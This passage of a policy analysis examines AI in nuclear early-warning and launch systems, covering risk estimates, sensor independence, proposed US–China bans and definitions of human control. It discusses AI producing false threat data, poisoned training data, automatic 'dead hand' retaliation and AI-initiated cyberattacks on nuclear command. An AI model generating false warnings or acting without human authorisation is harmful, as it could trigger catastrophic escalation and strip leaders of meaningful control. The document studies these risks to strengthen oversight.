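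They take this approach from the regulation of nuclear power. Early American rules required particular safety features without estimating how likely each kind of accident was. A major study in 1975 began to calculate those probabilities. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below, for example, one in 10 million per year.

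To estimate the risk, analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram of the ways an initial error could be caught or missed. Saltini and Pan use the example of an AI that invents threat data. Backup systems may correct the error, or officers may check the original readings. If both checks fail, staff could prepare a recommendation to strike on the basis of an attack that isn't happening. The calculation for that path is:

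*Yearly risk = false warnings per year × chance that backup systems miss one × chance that people then miss it*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI produced false threat data once every ten years, backup systems missed one case in 1,000, and people missed one in 100 of those. The yearly risk would be 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in a million. That is ten times the suggested limit, even with a human in the loop, and analysts would still have to add the risk from every other kind of error. If people instead missed 8%, the rate at which West Point cadets followed wrong advice, the risk would be eight times as high.

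The human part of the calculation is also the hardest to estimate. A false warning that has already got past the backup systems is likely to be convincing, so officers' success with ordinary errors would be a poor guide to how they would handle it. There are too few real cases to base an estimate on those instead. Saltini and Pan concede that these methods handle human and organisational factors poorly, so they would keep several layers of protection. They also accept that governments might be unable to calculate the risk with confidence, or might find even the lowest achievable risk too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would expose the weakness of relying on human control alone.

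The Lima statement is not a safety standard, since a system could satisfy it and still be likely to fail. But a numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch could also create false confidence if the numbers behind it were mostly guesses. It would also be hard to apply to a leader who deliberately used nuclear weapons in a real crisis because of bad advice, since that would not be an accidental launch in the usual sense. The limit would work better as an addition to human control than as a replacement, because a person who can refuse to fire is one of the protections included in the calculation.

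Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to start with a shared goal that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, and then agree on measurable limits. Research on how to estimate the risk would be useful even if the two governments never agreed on a number, because each could use the results to find weaknesses in its own systems.

### People make mistakes too

Keeping machines out of the process would not make it safe, because people also misread information under pressure. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement.

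AI could also have helped in the nuclear false alarms. Software trained to recognize how sunlight on clouds can look like a launch might have given Petrov a better reason to doubt the warning than his guess about American strategy. In 1980, even a simple program could have flagged the inconsistent missile counts. Lin also argues that AI could strengthen human control in some settings, and mentions that nuclear states give high priority to controlling access to their weapons.

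Faster analysis might give leaders more time. If software assessed a warning in one minute instead of five, a president could have four more minutes to question it. But the armed forces might use those minutes to launch sooner, or come to expect a faster decision. Extra time helps only if the leader can use it to learn something new, for example by speaking to the officers who run the sensors.

Whether AI reduces the risk depends partly on which mistakes it makes. If it wrongly dismisses a real attack, a country whose forces can survive the first strike may still be able to retaliate, but if it wrongly confirms a false alarm, the leader may start a nuclear war. AI is therefore safer when used to look for reasons to doubt a warning than when used to confirm one. This argument is weaker for a country that fears losing most of its nuclear weapons in a first strike, because waiting could leave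 it unable to retaliate. The more confident Chinese leaders are that their mobile missiles and submarines would survive, the longer they can spend questioning a machine's assessment.

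## Could AI be kept out of early-warning and launch systems?

The United States and China could probably agree to keep AI out of authorising and transmitting launch orders, because neither has much need for it there. Keeping AI out of early warning would mean giving up more, and might not make a mistaken launch less likely. A false warning is most dangerous when two sensors make the same mistake and seem to confirm each other, and conventional software can cause that too. Keeping an independent check on the AI could therefore matter more than banning it.

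The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Four proposals would do this. The first would bar AI only from authorising or transmitting a launch order, and the second would bar it from judging whether an attack is real. The third is a compromise that would allow AI in warning systems only alongside an independent channel that doesn't use it. The fourth would require a person's approval before AI could start an attack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

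### No AI in launch orders

The narrowest rule would allow only people and conventional software with fixed instructions to approve a launch order, check that it is genuine or carry it to the crews. This part of the system has to ensure that a weapon fires when the leader orders it and never fires otherwise. A machine-learning program could accept a false order or reject a real one, and engineers might not be able to find out why.

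The rule would also exclude an AI version of Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) describes how it reportedly works. Once someone has switched it on, a network of sensors looks for signs of a nuclear attack. If the sensors report one, Perimeter waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If no signal comes, it passes launch authority to a fairly junior officer on duty. The system was meant to let Soviet leaders take their time, since retaliation would follow even if they died. But a sensor fault during a break in communications could leave one officer with the authority to start a nuclear war.

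Perimeter dates from the 1980s, so a narrow ban on machine learning might not cover it. Depp and Scharre want the United States to reject dead hands altogether, and any standing launch order that relies on an algorithm.

The United States would give up little by accepting this. Some American analysts have called for a dead hand to counter faster weapons, but McGuire, the former State Department official, told ChinaTalk that removing people would add substantial risk for minimal benefit. American commanders are confident that crews will obey a president's order. He thinks Russia automated because it trusted its people less. China might give up more. AI that found working communications links after an American first strike could help China retaliate, and because its arsenal is smaller, an order that failed to get through would weaken its response more.

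Both countries would lose a useful tool if the rule also covered AI for network security. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is still pursuing this use. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin suggests using AI to control access to the weapons, for example by recognising authorised people from the way they walk. A sensible rule would let AI report an intruder but not approve, alter or block an order. But software that shut down a suspicious link would also block any order travelling over it.

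A government could evade the rule by having the leader approve a general plan and leaving the rest to machines. Vaddi, who led White House arms control policy under Biden, described a case in which a president chooses "option 1A" and autonomous weapons already in the region then attack their targets without further approval. He was thinking decades ahead, and said no American nuclear weapon works this way now.

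Nuclear-armed drones would make the rule even less clear. Sending out a drone, unlike firing a missile, is not a decision to strike, because the drone can come back. The order to strike would come later by radio, and the drone's software would have to receive it correctly. The American B-21 bomber will be able to fly without a crew. An air force general said in 2016 that it would always have one when carrying nuclear weapons, but Depp and Scharre point out that this was not official policy. They want the Pentagon to rule out nuclear weapons on any uncrewed craft designed to return. The American military has lost control of drones before, including a stealth drone that Iran obtained in 2011.

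A ban on AI in launch orders is worth having before any government is tempted to use it there, but it would remove little of today's risk. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own. According to an article in War on the Rocks, avoiding this scenario "does little to reduce the real risks of unintended nuclear launches". A mistaken launch is more likely to begin with people believing a false warning.

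### No AI in judging an attack

Under a ban on AI in attack assessment, officers would judge warnings using sensor readings and conventional software. AI might still help a radar track a missile, but officers could not use it to assess whether the country was under attack. The strictest version of the ban would remove AI from the sensors too.

The first argument for strict exclusion is that an AI would lack real attacks to learn from. Developers would have to train and test it largely on simulations, and it would learn any mistaken assumptions in them. Su and colleagues add that an opponent could corrupt the training data, and that the resulting errors could go unnoticed because these systems are opaque. Shanahan fears that using AI throughout nuclear command may give leaders "false confidence in the information" they receive.

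AI might also overwhelm the people who are supposed to check it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, points out that Petrov, the Soviet duty officer in 1983, had only one alarm to weigh and time to doubt it. With a modern AI system, he might have faced dozens of high-confidence alerts at once. That is speculation, and a well-designed system might have shown him fewer alerts. But Depp and Scharre, who favour some uses of AI in warning, also think it unrealistic to expect people to watch a machine for hours and then suddenly spot its mistake and take over.

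Lin offers six signs that a use of AI in nuclear forces is relatively safe:

- The stakes are low.
- Businesses already do something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- They can compare it with a clear right answer.
- The rest of the system works without it.
- Someone can limit the damage if it fails.

Predictive maintenance, which replaces parts shortly before they break, does well on most of these. Attack assessment does badly because the stakes are extremely high, officers have only minutes, and nobody can be sure of the right answer until warheads either land or don't arrive. Lin also warns against using AI for subjective judgements such as what an opponent intends, and judging intent is often part of deciding whether an attack is real.

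He doesn't rule out AI in warning, however. It could resolve conflicting signals faster, though it might also produce more false indications of attack in some circumstances. Depp and Scharre are more optimistic and think AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving detection and making a surprise attack less likely to succeed. Vaddi adds that faster detection might give a president time to consider riding out an attack before responding. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study by the American nuclear security organisation NTI. They list "improved warning confidence" among the opportunities, but report a range of views rather than a consensus.

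The disagreement is partly about whether to fear a missed attack more than a false alarm. Su and colleagues expect the fear of missing an attack to push governments to adopt AI faster.

Under a ban, the United States would lose speed and the better detection that McGuire expects from AI. China would probably lose more, because it is still building its network and could include AI from the start, while American officers have decades of experience with older software. If China is moving towards launch on warning, a ban would also deny it one way to save time.

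Either country could move the judgement into a system the ban allowed. Depp and Scharre give the example of an algorithm that detects signs of an opponent fuelling a missile. It could report "fueling", which describes what it has found, or "preparing to launch", which infers the opponent's intent. The first might prompt an analyst to look for more information, and the second might alarm a leader. The software could be identical apart from the label. A program that only filtered out weak signals would also influence the assessment, because officers would never see what it discarded.

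### What two alarms are worth

The value of a second sensor depends on how often it repeats the first one's mistakes. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack in a given period is one in a million, and each sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 periods. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much a leader could learn from an alarm.

In 100 million such periods there would be 100 attacks, and one sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real comes from dividing the real alarms by all the alarms:

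*Chance of attack = real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms)*

For one sensor, the share of alarms that are real is 99 ÷ 10,099, or about 1%. The sensor is very accurate, but attacks are so rare that nearly all its alarms are false.

A second sensor with entirely separate causes of error would repeat only one in 10,000 of those false alarms. Both sensors would sound for 98 real attacks and about one false alarm, so two alarms would mean a 99% chance of attack. If shared software made the second sensor repeat one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms, there would be about 1,000 double false alarms, and two alarms would mean about a 9% chance of attack.

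| What sounds | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 98 | 1 | About 99% |
| Two sensors with shared software | 98 | 1,000 | About 9% |
| The same two sensors, with a tenth as many false alarms each | 98 | 100 | About 50% |

The last row shows what might happen if AI greatly improved both sensors but both still relied on the same AI. Each sensor would give only a tenth as many false alarms, yet if both gave an alarm, the chance that the attack was real would be only about even. Alarms from two less accurate sensors with nothing in common would be much stronger evidence of a real attack.

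This reasoning applies whether or not the shared software is AI. If a total ban replaced a shared AI with a shared conventional program that repeated errors just as often, the chance of a real attack after two alarms would still be only 9%. If AI handled one sensor and an independent system handled the other, that chance could be 99%. A ban helps only if AI makes shared errors more common or harder to find, which is plausible because one model could interpret data from every satellite and radar.

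The calculation leaves out some things that matter in a crisis. If the chance of attack had risen to one in 1,000, a single alarm from one sensor would have about a 91% chance of being real. A leader who wrongly believed the danger was that high could take one false alarm as almost conclusive. AI-written intelligence reports that exaggerated the threat could cause this mistake even if the sensors used no AI. An enemy might also try to deceive both sensors at once, which an estimate based on accidental faults would not capture. Even a 99% chance that an attack is real leaves one chance in 100 of retaliating against an attack that never happened.

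### AI beside an independent channel

The United States already requires independent sensors for early warning, which the military calls dual phenomenology. Satellites and ground radars use different methods, so sunlight on clouds might fool one but is unlikely to fool both. Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should also require "dual algorithms", meaning two AI systems trained on different data by different methods.

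Two AI systems would be better than one, but they might share errors, since their developers would have few real attacks to learn from and might use similar simulations. A second warning channel without AI would avoid this problem. For example, AI could analyse satellite data while a separate team received radar readings through conventional software. The AI could raise an alarm, but officers could not treat it as confirmed until the radar team had also detected an attack.

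In the worked example, suppose two sensors that share an AI both sound an alarm, but an equally accurate third sensor that does not use the AI stays silent. The chance of a real attack falls from about 9% to about 0.1%. If the third sensor also sounds an alarm, the chance rises to 99.9%. The independent sensor would thus expose most of the AI's false alarms and make a real warning more convincing.

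The people on that channel would have to be independent too. If they saw the AI's conclusion first, they might interpret an unclear radar reading to match it. Officers could avoid this by recording their own judgement before looking at the AI's.

The main drawback of requiring two sensors to agree is delay, because radars detect a missile later than satellites do. The requirement would also cause more missed attacks. In the example, officers would fail to confirm about two attacks in 100, compared with one in 100 missed by a single sensor.

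The United States could follow this rule fairly easily, since it already has both kinds of sensor, though it would have to keep conventional software running alongside the new software. The rule might be harder for China. Su and colleagues describe an increasingly capable network of satellites and several kinds of radar, but outsiders do not know whether Chinese officers must wait for two of these systems to give the same warning. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast might arrive too soon for them to wait.

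A country can also make waiting safer. Lin points out that a country that got rid of forces vulnerable to a first strike, such as missiles in silos, would have no need to launch them on warning. He takes no position on whether the United States should do this. China is adding silos, which will make a slow second check less attractive to its leaders unless they are confident in their mobile missiles and submarines.

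The rule could easily be met on paper while the two channels shared a data link or software component that nobody had noticed, and a routine update could then introduce the same error into both. The channels also have to stay separate all the way to the officers' screens, because the faulty chip that caused the American false alarms of June 1980 corrupted messages between command centres, not the sensors.

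Neglect of the older channel could do as much damage as evasion. Officers who found it slow might stop practising with it, and budget officials might see it as a duplicate. To detect this neglect, the armed forces could switch the AI off during exercises and apply Lin's test of whether people can carry on competently without it.

Keeping an independent channel now would be easier than rebuilding one after AI had replaced it. Perry World House argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached soon would apply to capabilities that will still be changing for years rather than months. If that is right, both governments have time to set the rule before their warning systems depend on AI.

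### No AI-initiated attacks on nuclear command

An AI system outside either country's nuclear forces could also cause a nuclear crisis by breaking into the other side's command network. Two participants in a US–China Track II dialogue proposed rules to prevent this in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Under the proposal by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, only people could start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would ban autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

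In practice, engineers would have to build limits into any AI that can attack networks, for example by blocking it from known nuclear systems unless an officer gave permission. This would reduce the risk that a faulty or hijacked program would attack without orders and that the victim would mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear strike. Jiang also worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might take the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

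Under the rule, either military could still attack the other's nuclear command if a person ordered it. American strategy includes threatening an opponent's nuclear forces, as Vaddi notes, so planners in Washington may want that option in a war. Chinese planners might want to disable American satellites early in a conflict over Taiwan. Both militaries would lose speed, especially in defence, since automated software can counterattack within seconds. The rule could reduce this loss by letting defensive AI block traffic on its own country's networks but not enter the other's.

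It would be hard to say when an AI had started an attack. An officer might approve a month-long operation against "military communications" and let the software choose the networks. A program might accidentally spread from a conventional network to a nuclear one. Breaking in to spy can require the same access as breaking in to cause damage, so each government could claim it was only gathering intelligence. Requiring a person to approve every nuclear-related network as a target would solve the first problem but not the other two.

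The ban would also do little to help the victim of an attack tell whether a person had approved it, because the damage would look the same either way. The attacking government could say its AI had acted without permission, but it might say that about a deliberate attack too. Jiang proposes a military hotline for such explanations, though Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023.

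A ban on all peacetime cyber intrusions into nuclear command networks, by people or machines, would be clearer than a ban on only AI-initiated attacks, because the victim would not have to work out who had approved an intrusion. But both countries would find the narrower ban easier to accept, because the broader one would require them to stop spying on these networks and preparing to disrupt them in war.

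### Systems with both conventional and nuclear roles

All four rules need to define which systems count as nuclear, but many military systems serve both nuclear and conventional purposes. Su and colleagues report that China's joint command posts, for example, are thought to collect and analyse data from the country's entire warning network, although nuclear orders probably bypass the joint commands. A ban on AI in nuclear warning could therefore affect posts that would also help run a conventional war over Taiwan, where Chinese commanders have strong reasons to want AI.

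The United States has similar overlaps. Lin cites a 2023 Pentagon plan to use AI to monitor the airspace around Washington. The system is meant for air defence, but it might also detect a cruise missile aimed at the president, and radar could not show whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead.

The two countries also mean different things by NC3. According to Su and colleagues, in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American definition covers the infrastructure for everything from situational awareness to force management. If both governments promised to keep AI "out of NC3", the American promise would be much broader.

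The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 showed how dangerous this overlap can be. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance and target recognition, and one strike targeted an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. A ban on AI-initiated attacks on nuclear command would probably not have covered this strike, since the target was an air base and nothing suggests that an AI ordered it.

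Governments could separate nuclear and conventional roles by building satellites and networks only for nuclear forces. That would be expensive, and it would show an enemy which ones to destroy. Treating every shared system as nuclear would avoid the expense, but it would keep AI out of a large part of conventional warfare. It would also encourage each country to claim protection for ordinary military targets.

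Rules for warning would be more practical if they were based on how officers use the information. A shared command post could use AI to track ships and aircraft, but its officers would need confirmation from a channel without AI before reporting a nuclear attack. Neither country would have to tell the other which sensors it used for both tracking and nuclear warning.

That approach doesn't work for the ban on AI-initiated attacks, because the attacker has to know beforehand which satellites and networks serve nuclear forces. In Lin's example, the programmers of the AI that attacks satellites might not know that its targets had a nuclear role. Each government would have to tell the other about at least some of the systems it wanted protected. China has more to lose from revealing this, so a first version of the ban might cover only systems that both sides can already identify, such as known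 early-warning satellites.

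## Can the two governments agree on what human control means?

The two governments could probably agree that no nuclear weapon may be fired unless an authorised person orders it at the time and is free to refuse. Agreeing on what that person must know first would be much harder, because such a rule would limit how each country uses AI in early warning. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the nuclear-armed states had no agreed definitions for the use of AI in nuclear operations as of July 2026, and the major ones weren't discussing how to put human control into practice. Bessent has since said that the new US–China dialogue on AI should cover human judgment, but neither government has announced that it will discuss definitions.

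Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" in September 2026. He wanted to stop the two countries from using identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy, The Straits Times reported. He also proposed a red line against AI "independently" deciding to use nuclear weapons. That word needs a shared definition too, because if a leader approved a machine's recommendation within seconds, either government could say that the machine had not decided independently.

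### Two glossaries

Jiang belongs to a group that has worked on this problem since before the Lima meeting. In October 2019 the Brookings Institution and CISS, the Tsinghua University research centre, began a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, in which experts and former officials meet without speaking for their governments. Each team found it needed to know what the other meant by common terms, so each wrote a glossary. Brookings published the American one eleven weeks before the Lima meeting (Brookings 2024) and has since added ten terms. The Chinese experts have published theirs in instalments.

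The glossaries help each side understand the other, but they don't commit either government to anything. The American experts took many of their definitions from government publications, yet they state that none is official and that government policy overrides them. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) noted that the two teams still had no mutually agreed glossary. It also claimed that the Chinese side was becoming more concrete about meaningful human control while the Americans didn't use the term. The Pentagon does prefer other words, but the American glossary defines the term in some detail. Under that definition, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure that the attack is lawful. The weapon must also be designed and tested, and its operators trained, to make their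 control effective.

This definition would be a reasonable starting point for nuclear weapons, although it was written for weapons in general and does not mention time. The glossary is less helpful on the decision to fire. It lists six steps under the heading "chain of decision", including "action authorization" and "decision confirmation", but the four definitions that follow all concern finding and checking targets, so it does not define authorisation.

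The dialogue has also produced essays. Sisson described in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* how a crisis caused by military AI might unfold, and three other participants responded. One of them, the Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao, discussed how closely people should supervise different military systems. The table compares American definitions with the nearest Chinese usage. The Chinese entries are government positions, except for Sun's, which is his own view.

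| Term | American usage | Chinese usage |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Selects and attacks targets without further human action once switched on, even if someone can override it (Pentagon, 2023) | Lethal, free of human control throughout its task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond human expectations (2018) |
| Human in the loop | A person must select and authorise specific targets (Pentagon, 2012) | Nuclear command needs a human either in the loop or on the loop (Sun) |
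| Human control | A human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use (2026) | People take ultimate responsibility, and relevant weapons stay under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions" (2025) |

### In the loop or on the loop

Whether a human is in the loop or on the loop could matter most for nuclear weapons. A system with a human in the loop waits for approval before launching, while one with a human on the loop launches unless someone stops it. If the officer in charge were slow, unreachable or dead, the second system would still fire.

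The Trump administration has promised a human in the loop "in all cases". Sun would accept strict versions of either arrangement for nuclear command. He may not have meant to allow a launch by default, since he also wants people to remain accountable and complains that their role is often reduced to "formal approval or symbolic oversight". But if a specialist writing about nuclear risk can treat the two arrangements as alternatives, negotiators could too.

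The Pentagon's definition is also not entirely clear for nuclear weapons. It requires a person to select targets as well as authorise the attack. If software chose the targets and the president approved the package, a strict reader could say nobody was in the loop. American officials would probably answer that the president had selected the package. The Pentagon wrote the definition for people operating weapons, whose role differs from that of a president choosing among prepared war plans.

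### Control, command and judgment

"Human control" has a narrower meaning in American military doctrine than in everyday English. The Brookings glossary distinguishes command, the authority to give orders, from control, the act of giving them. It adds that the "personnel or systems" exercising control often act for a commander without holding that authority. Under these definitions, software could exercise control over nuclear forces while a person kept command. The Lima statement is about who makes the decision, which is closer to what American officers call command.

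The Chinese government's 2025 wording is mainly about ensuring that weapons obey orders. Its stated purpose is to prevent unauthorised actions, such as a weapon firing without an order. If a leader ordered a launch because of a false AI warning, the launch would be authorised, so it would not be the kind of failure the wording describes. China also says that people must take ultimate responsibility, but a leader can be responsible for a decision without having understood the evidence for it.

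For autonomous weapons in general, the Pentagon's directive refers to judgment rather than control, requiring designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment in advance. For example, an officer who decides when to switch on a ship's automatic missile defence has used judgment, even if the system then chooses every shot. "Control" suggests that someone can still influence what happens afterwards. The Pentagon also decides what level is appropriate, so it can allow more autonomy in some weapons than in others.

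This flexibility makes sense for missile defence, where a person may be too slow to approve each shot. It would be dangerous in nuclear command, because a president who switched on an automatic retaliation system years earlier could be said to have exercised judgment. American nuclear policy instead uses the stricter language of a human "in the loop". But the Pentagon's general rules may be changing. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), Trump ordered the Pentagon in a June memorandum to update the directive so that AI respects operational authorities and the chain of command. Like the Chinese white paper, that instruction concerns who may give orders more than how well they understand the situation.

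Diplomats have argued over variations such as "human oversight" and "human judgement" since the mid-2010s, according to HCSS (2025), a Dutch security research centre. Adding "meaningful" has helped a little. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* describes broad agreement that it is not enough for a person simply to approve what an AI suggests. But the Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence research centre, notes that the United States, China and Russia have still not agreed on what the term means operationally.

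### What counts as autonomous, and what counts as AI

The Chinese description of autonomous weapons in the table comes from a 2018 paper for United Nations talks. If a weapon must have all five features to qualify, very few ever will. Armies have little reason to build a weapon they can't stop, so China could support a ban on such weapons without giving up anything it was likely to want. The American definition covers far more weapons, because it counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it.

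Suppose both governments promised that no autonomous system would launch nuclear weapons, and one of them then built a retaliation system that fired by itself but had an off switch. This system would break the promise under the American definition, but might not under the 2018 Chinese description, because someone could stop it. The Chinese paper was not about nuclear command, and a Chinese official might well reject such a system on other grounds, but the promise alone would not settle whether the system was allowed.

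"AI" is hard to define for a different reason. The Brookings glossary, following the Pentagon, defines it as machines' ability to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, but which tasks those are changes as machines take over more work. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that existing early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. An older program that identifies missile tracks does work that once required trained analysts, so a government could count it as AI or exclude it as ordinary automation. A narrower term such as "machine learning" would be clearer, but it would leave out a dead hand built on fixed rules. It may be safer to define what a person must be able to do, whatever kind of software is involved.

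"Decision to use" is also ambiguous. Shanahan, a retired general who specialises in military AI, describes Biden and Xi as having agreed that AI must never supplant human judgment in the "authorization or execution" of a launch. Their statement does not mention execution, so other readers probably interpret it too broadly as well. The American promise also covers a president's decision to stop using nuclear weapons, but the Lima statement doesn't mention stopping. If a leader ordered several waves of strikes and then lost contact, it would therefore be unclear whether software could carry on with the later waves.

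### From a principle to a test

In a November 2026 article for the Arms Control Association, Darryl Scarborough calls for operational safeguards. A safeguard is operational if officers can tell from their own procedures whether they are following it. "No launch without a spoken order from the president" would meet that standard, but "maintain human control" does not.

Such tests could draw on several official and expert texts. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who also responded to Sisson, proposes that American and Chinese forces require "affirmative human authorization" before using any weapon in routine peacetime encounters, for example when their ships shadow each other. His phrase would rule out having a human only "on the loop", able to stop a system that otherwise acts by itself, because failing to object isn't authorisation. Officers could apply the same rule to a nuclear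 launch order.

The United States, Britain and France also set a precedent on decision time in a working paper they submitted to a 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They supported procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) highlight this passage in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. It doesn't mention AI, but it addresses rushed decisions, one of the main dangers of relying on AI. Su and colleagues want governments to move beyond the phrase "human in the loop" and work out exactly how much human control they require.

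Sun argues that governments should be able to show that human control is real, because in many systems the person has little chance to intervene. An armed force could start by asking its officers whether they had ever rejected the machine's advice in an exercise, and what happened when they did. The human role would be nominal if no officer had ever rejected the advice, even when planners had deliberately made it wrong.

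### A sample definition

A definition based on these ideas, and on the case for an independent warning channel, could read as follows. A decision to use nuclear weapons is under human control only if:

- The person or body that national law authorises makes the decision after the events that prompt it. An earlier instruction to fire automatically does not count.
- Those deciding know which evidence and advice came from software, and can question someone who understands how reliable it is.
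- They have time to ask those questions and to consider waiting.
- At least one source of evidence for the main reason to fire does not depend on the same software as the others.
- They can refuse or delay, and no weapon fires without their order.

The wording on who decides fits both the American president and China's Central Military Commission. It also allows a lawful successor to take over if an attack kills the leadership. The definition would apply to first use as well as retaliation, because a leader might consider using nuclear weapons after reports of a conventional defeat. Software could have distorted those reports too.

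Neither government can guarantee a minimum number of minutes for deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, because the time available depends on where an enemy launches its missiles. Planners could also treat a fixed minimum as enough even when more time was available. A more realistic promise would be to give any time saved by AI to the people deciding, rather than use it to launch sooner.

### Trying the definition on three cases

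Suppose an AI ranks possible strikes and the president picks the first on the list. The Lima statement would permit this, because the president makes the choice. The sample definition would permit it only if the staff told the president that software had ranked the options, and an officer could explain why one came first and what the software had left out. The president would also need time to ask for something else, including no strike at all.

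The omissions may be the greater problem, since a president can question a poor option but may not think of a good one that is missing. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive menus of responses generated by an algorithm, and that AI also shortens the time available for judgment. Human planners have always narrowed a president's choices too. The definition cannot guarantee a complete list, but it would rule out a planning system whose ranking no officer could explain, making it harder for the staff to present a machine's ranking as their own considered advice.

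An attack warning that comes only from AI is a clearer case. Suppose one model combines all the satellite and radar data and produces a high-confidence warning that missiles are on their way. The leader speaks to the duty officers, considers the warning for ten minutes and orders retaliation. This decision again satisfies the Lima statement, but it fails the sample definition because all the evidence has passed through the same model, and the officers can only repeat its output. It would fail even if the model were more accurate. It would pass if a separate team had detected the missiles on radar without using the model.

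This is the condition the two governments would be least likely to accept, because waiting for an independent source causes delay. Under the definition, a leader would have to wait for the second source and could lose some missiles on the ground in the meantime. Once a warhead had exploded, the explosion would itself be independent evidence. Even the United States, which already wants several sensors to agree, has not promised China that a president would wait for them.

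An automatic retaliation system most clearly fails the sample definition. If a computer launches missiles because sensors detect nuclear explosions and communications with the capital are down, nobody has made a decision after the attack and nobody can refuse. Under the definition's first condition, switching the system on doesn't count as the leader's decision to launch.

The Soviet Perimeter system is a harder case because it reportedly left the final step to a junior officer, who could presumably have refused to fire. Its passing the test would depend on whether the law authorised that officer to decide and whether the bunker received any evidence besides the system's own readings. If the officer was isolated and could see only that the system had activated, the arrangement would fail the evidence requirement.

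Some governments might want to keep the option of automatic retaliation. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that automation could make a nuclear threat more believable, because the country making it would seem unable to back down. They tested this on British members of parliament and the public with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to Estonia's aid. They conclude that governments should take seriously the risk of a state automating launches to coerce others. Such a state would have good reason to resist a definition of human control that ruled out automated launches.

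### Should the terms stay vague?

The advantage of vague terms is that governments can accept them. If American negotiators had insisted before Lima on a definition covering warning data, they might have reached no agreement. Xiao Qian, another Chinese participant in the exchange with Sisson, calls the Lima statement "a valuable precedent" for agreement on matters of existential importance. It would not have set that precedent if the two sides had still been arguing about the meaning of "decision" when Biden left office.

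A precise definition can also permit too much, because once governments list what they forbid, their lawyers may treat everything else as allowed. An arms maker could escape China's 2018 description, for example, by adding an off switch. Among other gaps, the sample definition does not cover AI that helps choose targets in peacetime, and a planner could cite that omission as permission. The sample definition may also forbid too much, including practices that involve no AI. Its rule against earlier instructions might seem to prohibit sealed orders telling a submarine crew to retaliate if their government had been destroyed, unless the crew had legal authority to decide for themselves.

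These are good reasons to write a definition carefully, but they don't justify having none. The two governments could keep the Lima statement as the general rule, describe the definition as a minimum, and add that leaving something out of the definition does not permit it. Vagueness can also prevent agreement. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia, in comments to the United Nations, opposed including "meaningful human control" and similar terms in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. Russia may have been looking for a reason to object, but a clear definition would have removed this one.

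Defining terms would probably be easier to start than to finish. Some of the Chinese experts who advise against rushing into military talks do want the two countries to deepen their shared principles, and discussing terms could be a way to do that. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons, whereas The Straits Times describes American responsibility as spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. American officials might therefore have to agree on a position among themselves before they could offer one to China.

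The easiest first step would be for the two governments to exchange answers about particular cases, without agreeing on a full definition. Each could say whether a launch that goes ahead unless someone stops it counts as under human control, and whether a leader may decide in advance by switching on an automatic system. Neither would have to reveal where its weapons are or how its sensors work. If both answered no to both questions, they would have ruled out two of the most dangerous readings of the Lima statement. If one refused to answer, the other would have reason to doubt that they had agreed on the same thing in 2024.

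## Could either side check that the other complies?

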